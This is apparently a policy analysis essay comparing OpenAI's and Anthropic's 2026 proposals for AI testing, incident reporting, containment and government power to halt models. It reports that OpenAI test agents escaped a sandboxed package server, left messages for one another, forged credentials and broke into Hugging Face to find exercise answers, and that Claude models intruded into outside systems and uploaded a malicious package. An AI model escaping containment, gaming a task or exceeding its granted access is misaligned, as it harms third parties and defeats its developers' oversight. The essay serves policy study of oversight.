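Outside organizations certified by CAISI would also periodically assess the largest developers. Their first priorities would include models that companies use internally without releasing, and progress toward recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems drive the development of more capable AI systems. This partly answers the objection that a single test before launch misses too much. Without these assessments, a company could use a very dangerous model internally for months before CAISI saw it.

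The order makes sense, because an agency should not have to test models before it can. But OpenAI gave no date or standard for deciding that CAISI was ready, so Congress could pass the law and wait years for the mandatory part to take effect. The Institute for Security and Technology raised a related problem, which is that there are no agreed ways to measure RSI and loss of control. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop the RSI measures with the companies it would be measuring, although whoever designs the test largely decides what counts as dangerous. The institute accepted that CAISI would need industry's expertise, but wanted it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content.

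The lack of a veto drew more attention. The institute compared the arrangement to a well-funded government red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure requirement. It thought the arrangement was workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophic ones, because publishing a warning does not prevent the release and suing the company afterwards does not undo the harm. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told reporters that it was too early to discuss requiring government approval.

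Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, was less worried because he expected the executive branch to act on a sufficiently alarming test result, with or without specific authority, and the major labs to cooperate. The order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later that month suggests that he was right about the executive branch. But relying on the executive branch's discretion is much worse than having a rule, since neither the company nor the public can know beforehand which results would lead it to act.

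### What happens when CAISI runs out of time?

Suppose eight models covered by the law arrive in one quarter and CAISI can finish only five evaluations by the deadline. Under OpenAI's rule, the developers of the other three may release them without a CAISI evaluation and without penalty, even though the evaluation is nominally mandatory.

This supports the Institute for Security and Technology's criticism that the requirement binds only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. If eight models needed evaluation and CAISI had the staff for only two, it would miss the other six. The requirement also offers the least protection in the busiest periods, which may well be the most dangerous ones if competitors are rushing to answer each other's releases.

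How much the gap matters depends on which three of the eight models go untested. If CAISI can set its own order, it will presumably start with the models that look most dangerous. If it has to test them in the order they arrive, the most dangerous could be sixth in line, and a developer that expected a bad result might deliberately submit its model in a busy month. OpenAI's thresholds for re-evaluation could help a lot. If three of the eight models were minor updates that fell below the threshold, CAISI would have only five evaluations to do, which is as many as it can handle.

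The developers of the three models would still have to run their own evaluations and publish reports on them. OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that lacked "a recognized safety evaluation", which would give a company with government customers a reason to wait for CAISI. OpenAI did not specify whose evaluations would count as recognized, so a private evaluation might qualify.

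The institute proposed either funding CAISI to match the number of releases or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. In the example, a one-quarter extension works well if the eight models were a one-off surge. If only four arrive in each later quarter, CAISI carries over three models, then two, then one, then none, and no model waits more than one extra quarter. But if eight arrive every quarter, the backlog grows by three a quarter and reaches 12 within a year. An extension then only postpones the problem, because CAISI needs 60% more capacity to keep up.

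Funding would help CAISI only up to a point. A draft House bill implied roughly $100 million a year for it, well above the $59.2 million that Egan and colleagues had recommended. The institute thought computing power would be relatively cheap, since testing a model takes far less of it than training one. Hiring experts would be harder, because AI companies also want them.

There is a good case for giving CAISI some deadline to finish testing. OpenAI's plan denies CAISI the power to block a release, but without a deadline CAISI could block one by never finishing its tests, and the company would have no decision to challenge in court. Delay can also reduce safety, because the delayed model may have better safeguards than the one it would replace.

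In late June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration cited security concerns and was still building its framework for testing models. The request gave OpenAI some experience of an open-ended wait, and the company could reasonably want a law that specified how long such a wait could last. Mowshowitz thought mandatory testing was hard to object to if it was short and did not by itself block a release.

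These arguments support a deadline more strongly than they support automatic permission when CAISI misses it. A law could give CAISI one fixed extension, perhaps only for models flagged as dangerous by a quick first check. Developers would still know the latest possible date, and CAISI would have more time to examine the models that most needed it.

### Why OpenAI preferred CAISI to the NSA

OpenAI's blueprint appeared in the same week as an executive order that set up a voluntary testing program led by the NSA. Politico's *OpenAI diverges from White House on AI* (2026) reported that Lehane preferred CAISI because it already had agreements with the leading companies and could do sophisticated testing, whereas the NSA had no such relationship with them. He also worried that companies might not be able to tell when a model was capable enough to need scrutiny, because the order's process for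 deciding this was classified.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Mowshowitz quoted, took the secrecy argument further, and thought that testing by a civilian agency, mostly outside classified systems, would keep the process from becoming a licensing regime. Secrecy could lead to licensing because a company that does not know the threshold has to ask the agency before every major launch. Once every company does that, the agency's answer works much like a permit.

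Secrecy would also undermine OpenAI's own proposal. CAISI would have no veto, so its influence would depend largely on the developer having to publish its findings, and a developer cannot publish findings that the NSA has classified.

However, the disagreement was only about which agency should be in charge. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman publicly supported the order and wrote that it "gets the balance right". The NSA's expertise was not in dispute. Specialists from the NSA and CISA had helped CAISI with the hacking tests on o1 in 2024, and OpenAI's blueprint would have continued that kind of support.

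OpenAI had an obvious interest in having CAISI lead the testing. CAISI was a small agency that OpenAI knew well, and OpenAI had just proposed that it have no veto. Most companies would rather deal with an agency like that than with an intelligence agency. The public arguments for a civilian lead are sound despite OpenAI's interest, and Anthropic had also proposed putting NIST in charge of developing evaluations in its 2025 letter.

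Testing by a civilian agency is not necessarily public, though. In his *CAISI Letter* (June 26, 2026), Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies had been fighting over AI policy since the spring, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* (2026), and announcements of CAISI's testing agreements had disappeared from NIST's website. By August, the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

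Giving the NSA the lead would not have solved the shortage of testers. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that the executive order did not explain how the NSA and CISA would find the staff and money for the work. CISA had already lost a third of its workforce.

### Anthropic's independent evaluators

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would make developers responsible for finding a tester. It covers companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Within six months of the law passing, each company would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified outside evaluator. The evaluator would give its own view of the risks from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research.

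The evaluator would see the developer's full risk report, including the parts withheld from the public, and have access to the developer's most capable models. It could also question the developer and expect reasonable answers. This goes beyond testing a model's abilities. For example, an evaluator might agree that a model can help design a pathogen, then ask whether the developer's monitoring would catch someone trying to use it for that.

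The evaluator would have unusually strong publication rights. It would publish a review covering the quality of the company's reasoning, whether the company's redactions were justified, and whether the evaluator disagreed about the level of risk. The evaluator would have to protect trade secrets and national security information, but the company generally could not restrict anything else it published, including complaints about the company's conduct during the review. If evaluators could not publish such complaints, a developer could give them too little access and still advertise that an evaluation had taken place.

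The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer, and reviewers could not have major conflicts of interest. Evaluators would certify their independence, possibly disclosing their funding, shareholdings, board seats and past jobs. Anthropic also suggested waiting periods before evaluators could take jobs at AI companies, and an industry-wide fund so that developers would not pay their evaluators directly.

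Anthropic recognized that companies might shop around for lenient evaluators. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their published reasoning and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Random assignment would probably help more than anything else on the list, because evaluators could not win clients by being lenient. But the framework says only that agencies "could" do these things. A legislature could adopt the basic requirement without the ratings or random assignment, which would leave developers choosing and paying their own evaluators.

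Another weakness of Anthropic's proposal is that a model could come out between reviews with only the developer's own assessment. Evaluators would review a risk report that the developer publishes at least every six months, whereas OpenAI wanted an evaluation before each major release. But an evaluator that returns to the same company regularly can follow up on old problems, much as CAISI and UK AISI did in 2025.

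The main differences are as follows:

| | OpenAI: CAISI evaluation | OpenAI: certified assessors | Anthropic: independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before release | Periodic | Regular, starting within six months of the law |
| Main subject | The model and its safeguards | RSI, internal use of models, security | The developer's risk report and its models |
| What happens to the findings | Developer publishes them with its response | Assessor gives them to CAISI | Evaluator publishes its own review |
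| Who could block a release | Nobody | Nobody | Possibly a government agency, on certain findings |

### Should the evaluators be private at all?

OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed a large role for private evaluators, and both admitted that this industry barely existed. OpenAI wanted CAISI to certify assessors and give them grants. Anthropic wanted public or pooled money to help new organizations get started. OpenAI's later *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) again combined government evaluation with independent assessment.

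The Institute for Security and Technology questioned whether private assessors were needed. It compared model testing to FedRAMP, the federal program that relies on accredited private firms to check the security of cloud services. Using private firms makes sense when there are too many products for officials to check themselves. With only about five frontier developers, the institute argued, government assessors might be quicker to set up. They would also be harder for the industry to influence, since the companies would not be paying them, and closer to the classified information needed for the tests.

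Each developer releases several models and uses others internally, so counting developers underestimates the amount of testing needed. The institute acknowledged this and thought a mix of public and private assessors would be reasonable. If the law allowed it, a certified private firm could also take on the three evaluations that CAISI could not finish in the hypothetical quarter. OpenAI's blueprint allows companies to use outside testers before or during CAISI's review, but does not require an outside evaluation before release when CAISI runs late.

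Anthropic wrote that a government agency should ideally be able to perform the whole evaluation, including judging overall risk, and might one day replace private evaluators. But government staff can also have conflicts of interest. Many people qualified to work at CAISI have worked at the companies it would test, or may want to later, and the institute noted that OpenAI's hiring plan included no rules on recusal or waiting periods. Government testers also answer to an administration that may not want their findings published, as reportedly happened at CAISI in June 2026.

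## What did developers propose for reporting and containing AI incidents?

By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted a law requiring developers to report critical safety incidents, meaning the most serious failures and misuses of their models. Anthropic's proposal defined four kinds of incident and would give developers 15 days to report them. OpenAI's covered only deployed models and set no deadline. In July, OpenAI models broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Neither proposal would clearly have required OpenAI to report this. In September, OpenAI supported a rule that would have required it to tell Hugging Face, but not the government.

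### OpenAI's proposals before the summer of 2026

In November 2025 OpenAI proposed a "resilience ecosystem" for AI, modeled on cybersecurity and its emergency response teams, and said national governments should use industrial policy to encourage it. In cybersecurity, an emergency response team collects reports of attacks, helps find a fix and warns others who may be vulnerable. Most of these teams cannot give companies orders, so they rely on cooperation. OpenAI did not specify who would staff or fund an AI version.

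The ideas became more concrete in April 2026. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a summary of its industrial policy paper, included three that bear on emergencies:

- model-containment playbooks, or coordinated plans for limiting the harm from dangerous or uncontrolled AI systems
- a system for companies to tell the authorities about AI failures, misuse and near misses
- a global network of AI institutes that would share information about risks, coordinate evaluations and respond to crises

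Near misses are events that could have caused harm but did not. They are probably the most useful item on the list for a government to know about, because they are more common than disasters and happen while there is still time to fix the problem.

It is less clear how the international network would work in a crisis. Its members would presumably be testing bodies like CAISI and UK AISI, which would need either emergency powers of their own or a fast way to reach agencies that had them. OpenAI returned to the idea in its June blueprint, asking for "coordinated responses to serious incidents", but only among democratic nations. That leaves out China, although a dangerous Chinese model would be just as hard to contain as an American one.

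OpenAI's June blueprint also proposed making incident reporting a legal duty, but narrowed it to critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". These included dangerous model behavior, unauthorized access to sensitive model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and incidents related to the risks the law covered. The blueprint did not define "deployed", but it referred elsewhere to "internal deployments", so the duty might cover a model that staff use every day even if the public cannot use it. It probably would not cover a model still being tested.

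OpenAI gave no deadline for these reports, but it wanted Congress to build on existing state laws, which set deadlines. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours.

### Who would carry out a containment playbook?

If a model has copied itself onto a rented server and is still running there, somebody has to find the server, persuade or order the cloud company to shut it down, and check for other copies. If a freely downloadable model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, nobody can recall it, so responders have to get websites to stop hosting it and warn the companies that make DNA to order. These plans involve different people and legal powers, so a useful playbook has to be fairly specific.

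OpenAI's one-line summary describes the plans as "coordinated" but does not name anyone who would act. According to an anonymous *Policy Analysis* of the full paper, the government would be among those coordinating. *Policy Analysis* objected that the paper gave government no authority to act without the company's cooperation. In practice, the developer would therefore have to act first, since it knows the model best and controls its own servers.

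The summary does not name a signal either. A playbook could start with a bad test result, an observed event such as an escape, or a declaration by an official. The choice matters because a company that decides for itself when an emergency has begun has an incentive to wait. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper on China's emergency response system, offers a partial answer, in which developers would announce in advance how they test for dangerous capabilities, which results count as crossing a threshold, and what safeguards would follow. This works well for dangers that a test can reveal, but the paper proposed it only for the first two phases of a four-phase response, and it would not help much once a model had escaped.

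OpenAI's summary proposes no new powers for companies or agencies. It does not specify who could compel a cloud provider to cut off a customer, who would pay for the disruption, what would happen if the developer and the government disagreed about the danger, or who could declare the emergency over. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed that officials may act without an agreed plan. A playbook could at least have specified in advance who would assess the danger.

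### Anthropic's reporting scheme

Anthropic's June framework was much more specific about reporting. Anthropic proposed that a critical safety incident should mean any of the following:

1. Unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights out of the company's control, or deliberate, malicious and unauthorized changes to them.
2. Harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
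4. A model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

Anthropic's list closely follows California's SB 53 but clearly improves on it in one way, by counting the theft of model weights even if no one is hurt. SB 53 counts theft only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and a government that learns of a theft only after it has hurt someone has lost its best chance to respond. The first kind of incident on the list would also cover a model that copied itself to an outside server without anyone stealing it.

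The second and third kinds apply only after serious harm has happened. Anthropic wanted its definition of catastrophic risk to match California's, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only the first and fourth kinds can therefore warn the government before people get hurt.

Anthropic proposed giving developers 15 days to report an incident to a designated government agency. The deadline would run from when a developer discovered the incident, or discovered facts that would lead it to reasonably believe one had occurred. The second condition would stop a company from delaying its report by never formally deciding that an incident had occurred. The government would share reports with relevant federal agencies and national laboratories. Companies that failed to report could face civil penalties that increased with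 their global revenue and with repeated violations. The proposal did not include California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

Anthropic's framework would exempt reports from public-records laws, so journalists and citizens could not request them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report may describe a weakness the company has not yet fixed. But the exemption would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the agency did anything with a report. California has a similar exemption and partly makes up for it by requiring an annual public summary, with the companies' names removed, from 2027. Anthropic did not propose such a summary.

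### Preparing for biological and cyber attacks

The second half of Anthropic's framework aimed to make attacks less damaging, regardless of which model the attacker used or whether its developer had acted responsibly. Of the two companies' proposals, this part most resembles ordinary emergency planning.

For biology, Anthropic wanted monitoring systems that can detect any pathogen, including unknown ones, and forensic teams ready to deploy quickly and trace an outbreak's origin. Governments would stockpile respirators, preferably reusable, for essential workers and keep spare capacity to make more. They would also store the ingredients for vaccines and treatments and agree on clinical trial protocols in advance, so that testing a new drug would not begin with months of paperwork.

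Anthropic wanted governments to rehearse their response to biological incidents in live drills, with plans that assumed the worst outcomes modern biotechnology could produce. It also wanted a law requiring a public review after any nationally significant biological incident, deadlines for fixing what went wrong, and independent oversight of any fixes left undone. That oversight may matter as much as a stockpile, because governments often record the lessons of an outbreak and then stop funding the remedies.

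The cyber measures include a reserve of hardware for electricity and water companies. It would include protective relays, which disconnect faulty equipment before damage spreads, and the controllers that run pumps and other machinery. These devices can be slow to obtain, so an attack that destroyed enough of them could leave a region without power or water for a long time. Visiting engineers and shared security centers would help small utilities, rural electric cooperatives and regional hospitals.

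Anthropic also expected AI to find software flaws faster than people could deal with them. It wanted the national cybersecurity agency funded to process 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws as it did then, each within seven days. Operators of critical infrastructure would have to install fixes on a schedule suited to their industry.

Anthropic pointed out that most of these measures would be worthwhile even if AI turned out to be less dangerous than the company expects. Natural pandemics and ordinary hackers would justify many of them. But Anthropic described the list as priorities and directions rather than finished designs. It gave no cost estimates, and taxpayers and infrastructure operators, rather than Anthropic, would pay for most of the measures.

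Anthropic proposed far less on loss of control and automated AI research, writing that the resilience agenda for both was "less mature" and needed much more work from governments, researchers and industry. It named two promising directions, both of which OpenAI needed a month later: noticing and dealing with AI systems that their developers no longer control, and building the means to contain such systems or switch them off.

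### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, and a more capable research model for internal use only. They were supposed to reach the internet only through a server that supplied software packages.

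Instead of solving the exercises, the agents went looking for the answers. They broke out through the package server and guessed that Hugging Face might have the solutions. OpenAI published this chronology in a technical report on August 26:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet through the package server. Around this time, an internal team notices some unauthorized access. |
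| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents in an ExploitGym test but let the test continue. |
| July 5 | Responders find that someone has gained administrator control of the package server, and take it offline. |
| July 7 | Cyber tests resume after repairs. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was responsible. |
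| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests. |
| July 20 | The two companies match stolen credentials, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |

The agents ran code on 41 of the machines behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI (2026), they also used four accounts on other services but changed nothing in two of them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The company had reported the incident to law enforcement before publishing the disclosure.

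OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the June 27 alert, two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The agents had been leaving messages for each other on the package server. Some staff had noticed, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how significant this was when they repaired the server in early July.

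Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models it tried refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. In its June framework, Anthropic had asked the government to help developers vet users so that many more defenders could access cyber capabilities. Such vetting would have helped Hugging Face if it had taken place before the emergency.

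OpenAI's cleanup shows what a containment playbook would have to cover. On July 20 the company deleted 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. By July 23 staff reported shutting down every job using that family of research models, but on July 29 they found and stopped another version. Meanwhile, a separate internal model had found digital keys left behind by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down the model that started the trouble was not enough, even though this case was relatively easy because OpenAI owned the models and most of the computers involved.

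OpenAI then wrote an internal protocol that included some of what its April idea had lacked. The protocol would set out which model behaviors require escalation, such as attempts to get around boundaries or unauthorized coordination between agents, and how to respond at each level of severity. It would also specify which teams must take part and who can pause activity, isolate systems or approve a restart. The protocol gives the government no role in those decisions, but it would be a good starting point for a shared playbook.

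### Would OpenAI have had to report the attack?

OpenAI's April proposal for a system to report "AI failures, misuse, and near-misses" would easily have covered the break-in. It could also have covered the earlier escapes, which harmed nobody outside OpenAI. But the summary described an information-sharing system with no deadline or explicit duty to use it.

The reporting duty in OpenAI's June blueprint fits this incident less well. It covers incidents "involving deployed models", and the main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the incident mostly fell outside it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the public could already use it, so one could argue that the duty applied. OpenAI could reply that the copy under test had different safeguards and was not serving any customer. A company should have to report a break-in whether or not that reply is right.

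Anthropic's first three kinds of incident do not apply. The agents stole credentials and code, but OpenAI did not report the theft of any model weights. The damage was far below California's threshold for a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt.

Common Dreams quoted Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objected to calling the OpenAI incident a loss of human control. She thought people were mistaking a faulty reward for autonomy, on a task the AI had been directed and given access to do. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, stressed that "the AI itself was the attacker." Khlaaf seems right about the cause, but that does not show that OpenAI was in control. The agents acted against OpenAI's intent and got out again days after the company thought it had repaired the server.

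The fourth kind, deception to get around a developer's controls, comes closest. The agents forged administrator credentials and evaded OpenAI's network restrictions. ExploitGym tests hacking, but OpenAI did not design it to make models subvert OpenAI's own controls, so the exception for tests probably would not apply. But a lawyer could argue that tricking a server is different from deceiving the developer, or that the attack did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. These arguments would give a reluctant company a decent case for not reporting the attack, though a cautious one would report it.

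A bill in Congress had a similar gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the problem. As *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* pointed out, the bill required reports only of events such as 10 or more deaths, $100 million in damage, a model hiding its actions from monitoring, or loss of control. These events counted only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack happened during structured testing, so the bill would not have required a report of it. The draft was dated July 13, before anyone had disclosed the attack.

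The results are as follows, including OpenAI's later proposal:

| Proposal | Would it cover the attack? | Who would be told | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Yes, but with no stated duty to report | The authorities | Not specified |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Unclear, and probably not for the research model | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Possibly, as deception to get around controls | A designated agency | 15 days |
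| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | No, because it happened in a test | Nobody | Not applicable |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Yes | Hugging Face, and possibly others affected | "Prompt" |

### What OpenAI changed in September

In September, OpenAI proposed a rule that fits the attack almost exactly. Lehane wrote that companies should have to give "prompt written notice to affected parties" when a model breaches another organization's security during development or evaluation. The rule would apply only if the model gets around security controls without authorization and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. OpenAI had already advocated this in California.

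The rule closes two gaps by covering models under development, which the June duty probably did not, and by requiring a company to tell the victim. Telling the victim matters because Hugging Face spent several days investigating an attack by an unknown model while OpenAI had much of the explanation in its records. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, so the rule would not have made it act faster, but it would matter more for a company that preferred to keep quiet.

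The rule would still leave several gaps. "Prompt" could mean a day or a month, and the government would not receive the notice. The rule would also not cover the warning signs of May, June and early July. For example, when agents took over the package server, they broke into OpenAI's own system, so there was no other organization to notify. It is also unclear whether logging in with an accidentally published password and only reading what was there would count as materially accessing a protected system. Two of the four outside accounts may have been accessed this way.

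Lehane also supported federal reporting of "other serious AI incidents", but OpenAI was still working out which incidents should count seven weeks after disclosing one it called unprecedented. The omission is understandable, since a bad definition could produce thousands of useless reports. Still, OpenAI had a clear rule for telling victims but had not settled on one for telling the government. Wildeford had argued in July that the government needed to see what was happening inside AI companies and could not rely on them to volunteer the information.

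### The Claude intrusions

Anthropic's definition fit its own incidents even less well. Between July 30 and September 9, the company disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covered the early disclosures and the Hugging Face attack. According to Anthropic's September alignment assessment, the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

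As far as the public accounts show, none of the four cases would count as a critical safety incident under Anthropic's framework. The models did not steal weights, injure anyone or cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment, so the cases don't easily fit the fourth kind of incident. To its credit, Anthropic published all four, though it could have kept them from the government without breaking the rule it had proposed in June.

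OpenAI's September rule is better because it would give victims of the break-ins a right to notice if the models had materially accessed protected systems. It is less clear whether the rule would require notice for the malicious package. Anyone may be able to upload to a public repository, so the upload alone might not bypass any security controls. A right to notice could then depend on what the package did to the people who installed it.

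### Is 15 days soon enough?

The European Union's NIS2 directive requires companies in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing to report serious cyber incidents in stages. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Authorities can therefore start helping or warning others before anyone fully understands what happened.

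The Hugging Face attack shows how much the reporting deadline can matter. The agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code less than two days after they first stole secrets from its servers. OpenAI had discovered the takeover of its own package server on July 5. If a law had required a warning within 24 hours, it would have been due on July 6, five days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. If the law had instead required a report within 15 days, it would have been due on July 20, a week after the break-in ended.

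A warning on July 6 might well have changed nothing, since OpenAI thought its repairs had worked and would presumably have told the government so. But unlike a report filed after the attack, a warning could have given an outside expert time to ask why agents were leaving each other messages, or whether the tests really had to restart on July 7.

Faster reporting has drawbacks. Early reports are often wrong, and writing them takes time from people who are trying to stop an attack. A broad definition combined with a 24-hour deadline could also overwhelm a small agency with false alarms. These are good reasons to keep the first warning short and let companies correct it later, but weaker reasons to wait 15 days, particularly as Anthropic itself, in its framework, wanted AI tools to help organizations deal with breaches "within minutes or hours".

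Fifteen days is therefore too slow for an emergency. It may be suitable for a first detailed account of what went wrong, although OpenAI took 37 days after making the connection with Hugging Face to publish its technical report. A better law would keep the 15-day report Anthropic proposed and also require a warning within 24 hours for any incident that is still under way or could spread to others. California already has a 24-hour rule, but it applies only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so it probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face attack.

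Even a 24-hour reporting deadline starts only when a company recognizes that an incident has occurred. In July, OpenAI's agents were on the internet for 11 days before an alert led the company to stop them. The earlier signs were near misses. OpenAI had suggested in April that such events be reported, but neither the reporting duty it proposed in June nor the one Anthropic proposed would clearly have covered them.

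## When did developers accept that a government may stop a model?

Anthropic accepted that governments should have this power in June 2026, when it proposed that a government agency should be able to block or deter the release of a dangerous model and restrict one already in use. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, extended the proposal to training. As of early December, OpenAI wanted mandatory testing and shared rules on when development should slow or stop, but it had not endorsed giving any government body the power to stop a particular model. Neither company had supported such a power in 2024.

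### Enforcement before harm, 2024–2025

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. One dispute was over pre-harm enforcement, which means penalizing or restraining a company for poor precautions before anyone has been hurt.

In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Its main request was for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", meaning that the state would hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of deciding which precautions they should take. Anthropic's reasons were that such catastrophes were "still hypothetical" and that the industry was still working out best practices. A weakness of deterrence is that a company may not be able to pay for a large enough catastrophe.

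Legislators then dropped a proposed new regulator and narrowed pre-harm enforcement. Anthropic still objected that an existing state agency could now set binding requirements for private auditors, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). It was also concerned that the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) before any harm had occurred. In its August letter, Anthropic (2024) called this power much narrower than in the earlier version but "still a vector for overreach".

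OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in an August 21 letter and argued for federal regulation instead. The letter does not appear to have specifically addressed enforcement before harm occurs. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

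Until 2026, Anthropic wanted the government to know more about frontier models but not to stop them. Its October 2024 post, *The case for targeted regulation*, mainly proposed that governments require developers to publish their safety policies and test results, and that governments have some way to check their accuracy. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 a year later, it contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

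### What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

In the essay that accompanied Anthropic's June framework, Amodei argued that government should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model, just as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

The framework turned this into a set of options. A government agency would review what developers and their outside evaluators had written about each model. It could act if it found any of four violations:

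1. The developer had not completed and published the required risk reports, independent evaluations or system cards (documents describing a model's abilities and how the developer tested them).
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with safeguards. The harm had to involve biological weapons, hacking, loss of control or automated research.

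The agency could then pursue three kinds of remedy:

- fines for deploying models without adequately reducing their risks
- a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation
- in extreme cases, restrictions on the use of models already deployed

Anthropic also listed ways to prevent the agency from abusing these powers:

- **Court enforcement:** The agency would have to sue to obtain a remedy. If a catastrophe was imminent, it might be able to impose a temporary measure that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it, or the court could hear the case quickly.
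- **Limited discretion:** The agency could act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of the risk.
- **Equal treatment:** Models with equivalent abilities would face the same standards, and the agency could not favor or punish a developer for unrelated reasons.
- **Fast review:** A developer could challenge a remedy through an expedited court process.

Anthropic wrote that policymakers could mix and match the remedies and safeguards, so a legislature could adopt the fines and leave out the bans. Anthropic was firmly committed to some way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, and a fine can deter a deployment but can't block it.

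In its 2024 letters, Anthropic worried about letting the attorney general go to court before any harm had occurred, but in its 2026 proposal it presented having to go to court as a safeguard. The main difference is that the attorney general could have enforced all of SB 1047 this way, whereas the agency Anthropic proposed could sue only over the four violations.

### How the power would work in practice

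Three of the four violations concern missing or poor assessments, and only one concerns the danger itself. This makes the agency's job manageable, because checking whether an evaluator had access to a model is much easier than judging whether the model could help design a pathogen.

The weakness appears when the government knows something the evaluator does not. Suppose the NSA discovers that a released model can shut down a power grid, but the developer and its evaluator have rated the risk as low. Under Anthropic's suggested limits on the agency's discretion, the agency could not act on the NSA's discovery. It would have to show that the evaluation was inadequate or wait for a new one. The rule would also give developers a reason to avoid alarming conclusions in their risk reports, although Anthropic would prohibit materially misleading statements.

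First releases are another problem, because the fourth violation applies to models "as deployed" and the ban applies to further models. So a developer could release a dangerous model after only an internal assessment, and the agency could restrict it only in an extreme case. Amodei's essay was stricter, since he wanted models to pass technical testing and the government to block those that failed.

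The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came two days after Anthropic published the framework. With all the safeguards in place, an agency could not have acted just because a tester had found a way around Fable's protections. It would have needed one of the four violations and, unless it thought a catastrophe was imminent, a court's agreement. If other public models could find the same flaws, as the company said, the equal-treatment rule would have required the agency to restrict those models as well or leave Fable unrestricted. These safeguards would have protected Anthropic from an unjustified order, though they could also have delayed an order that was needed.

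### Did the June proposal reach models used only inside a company?

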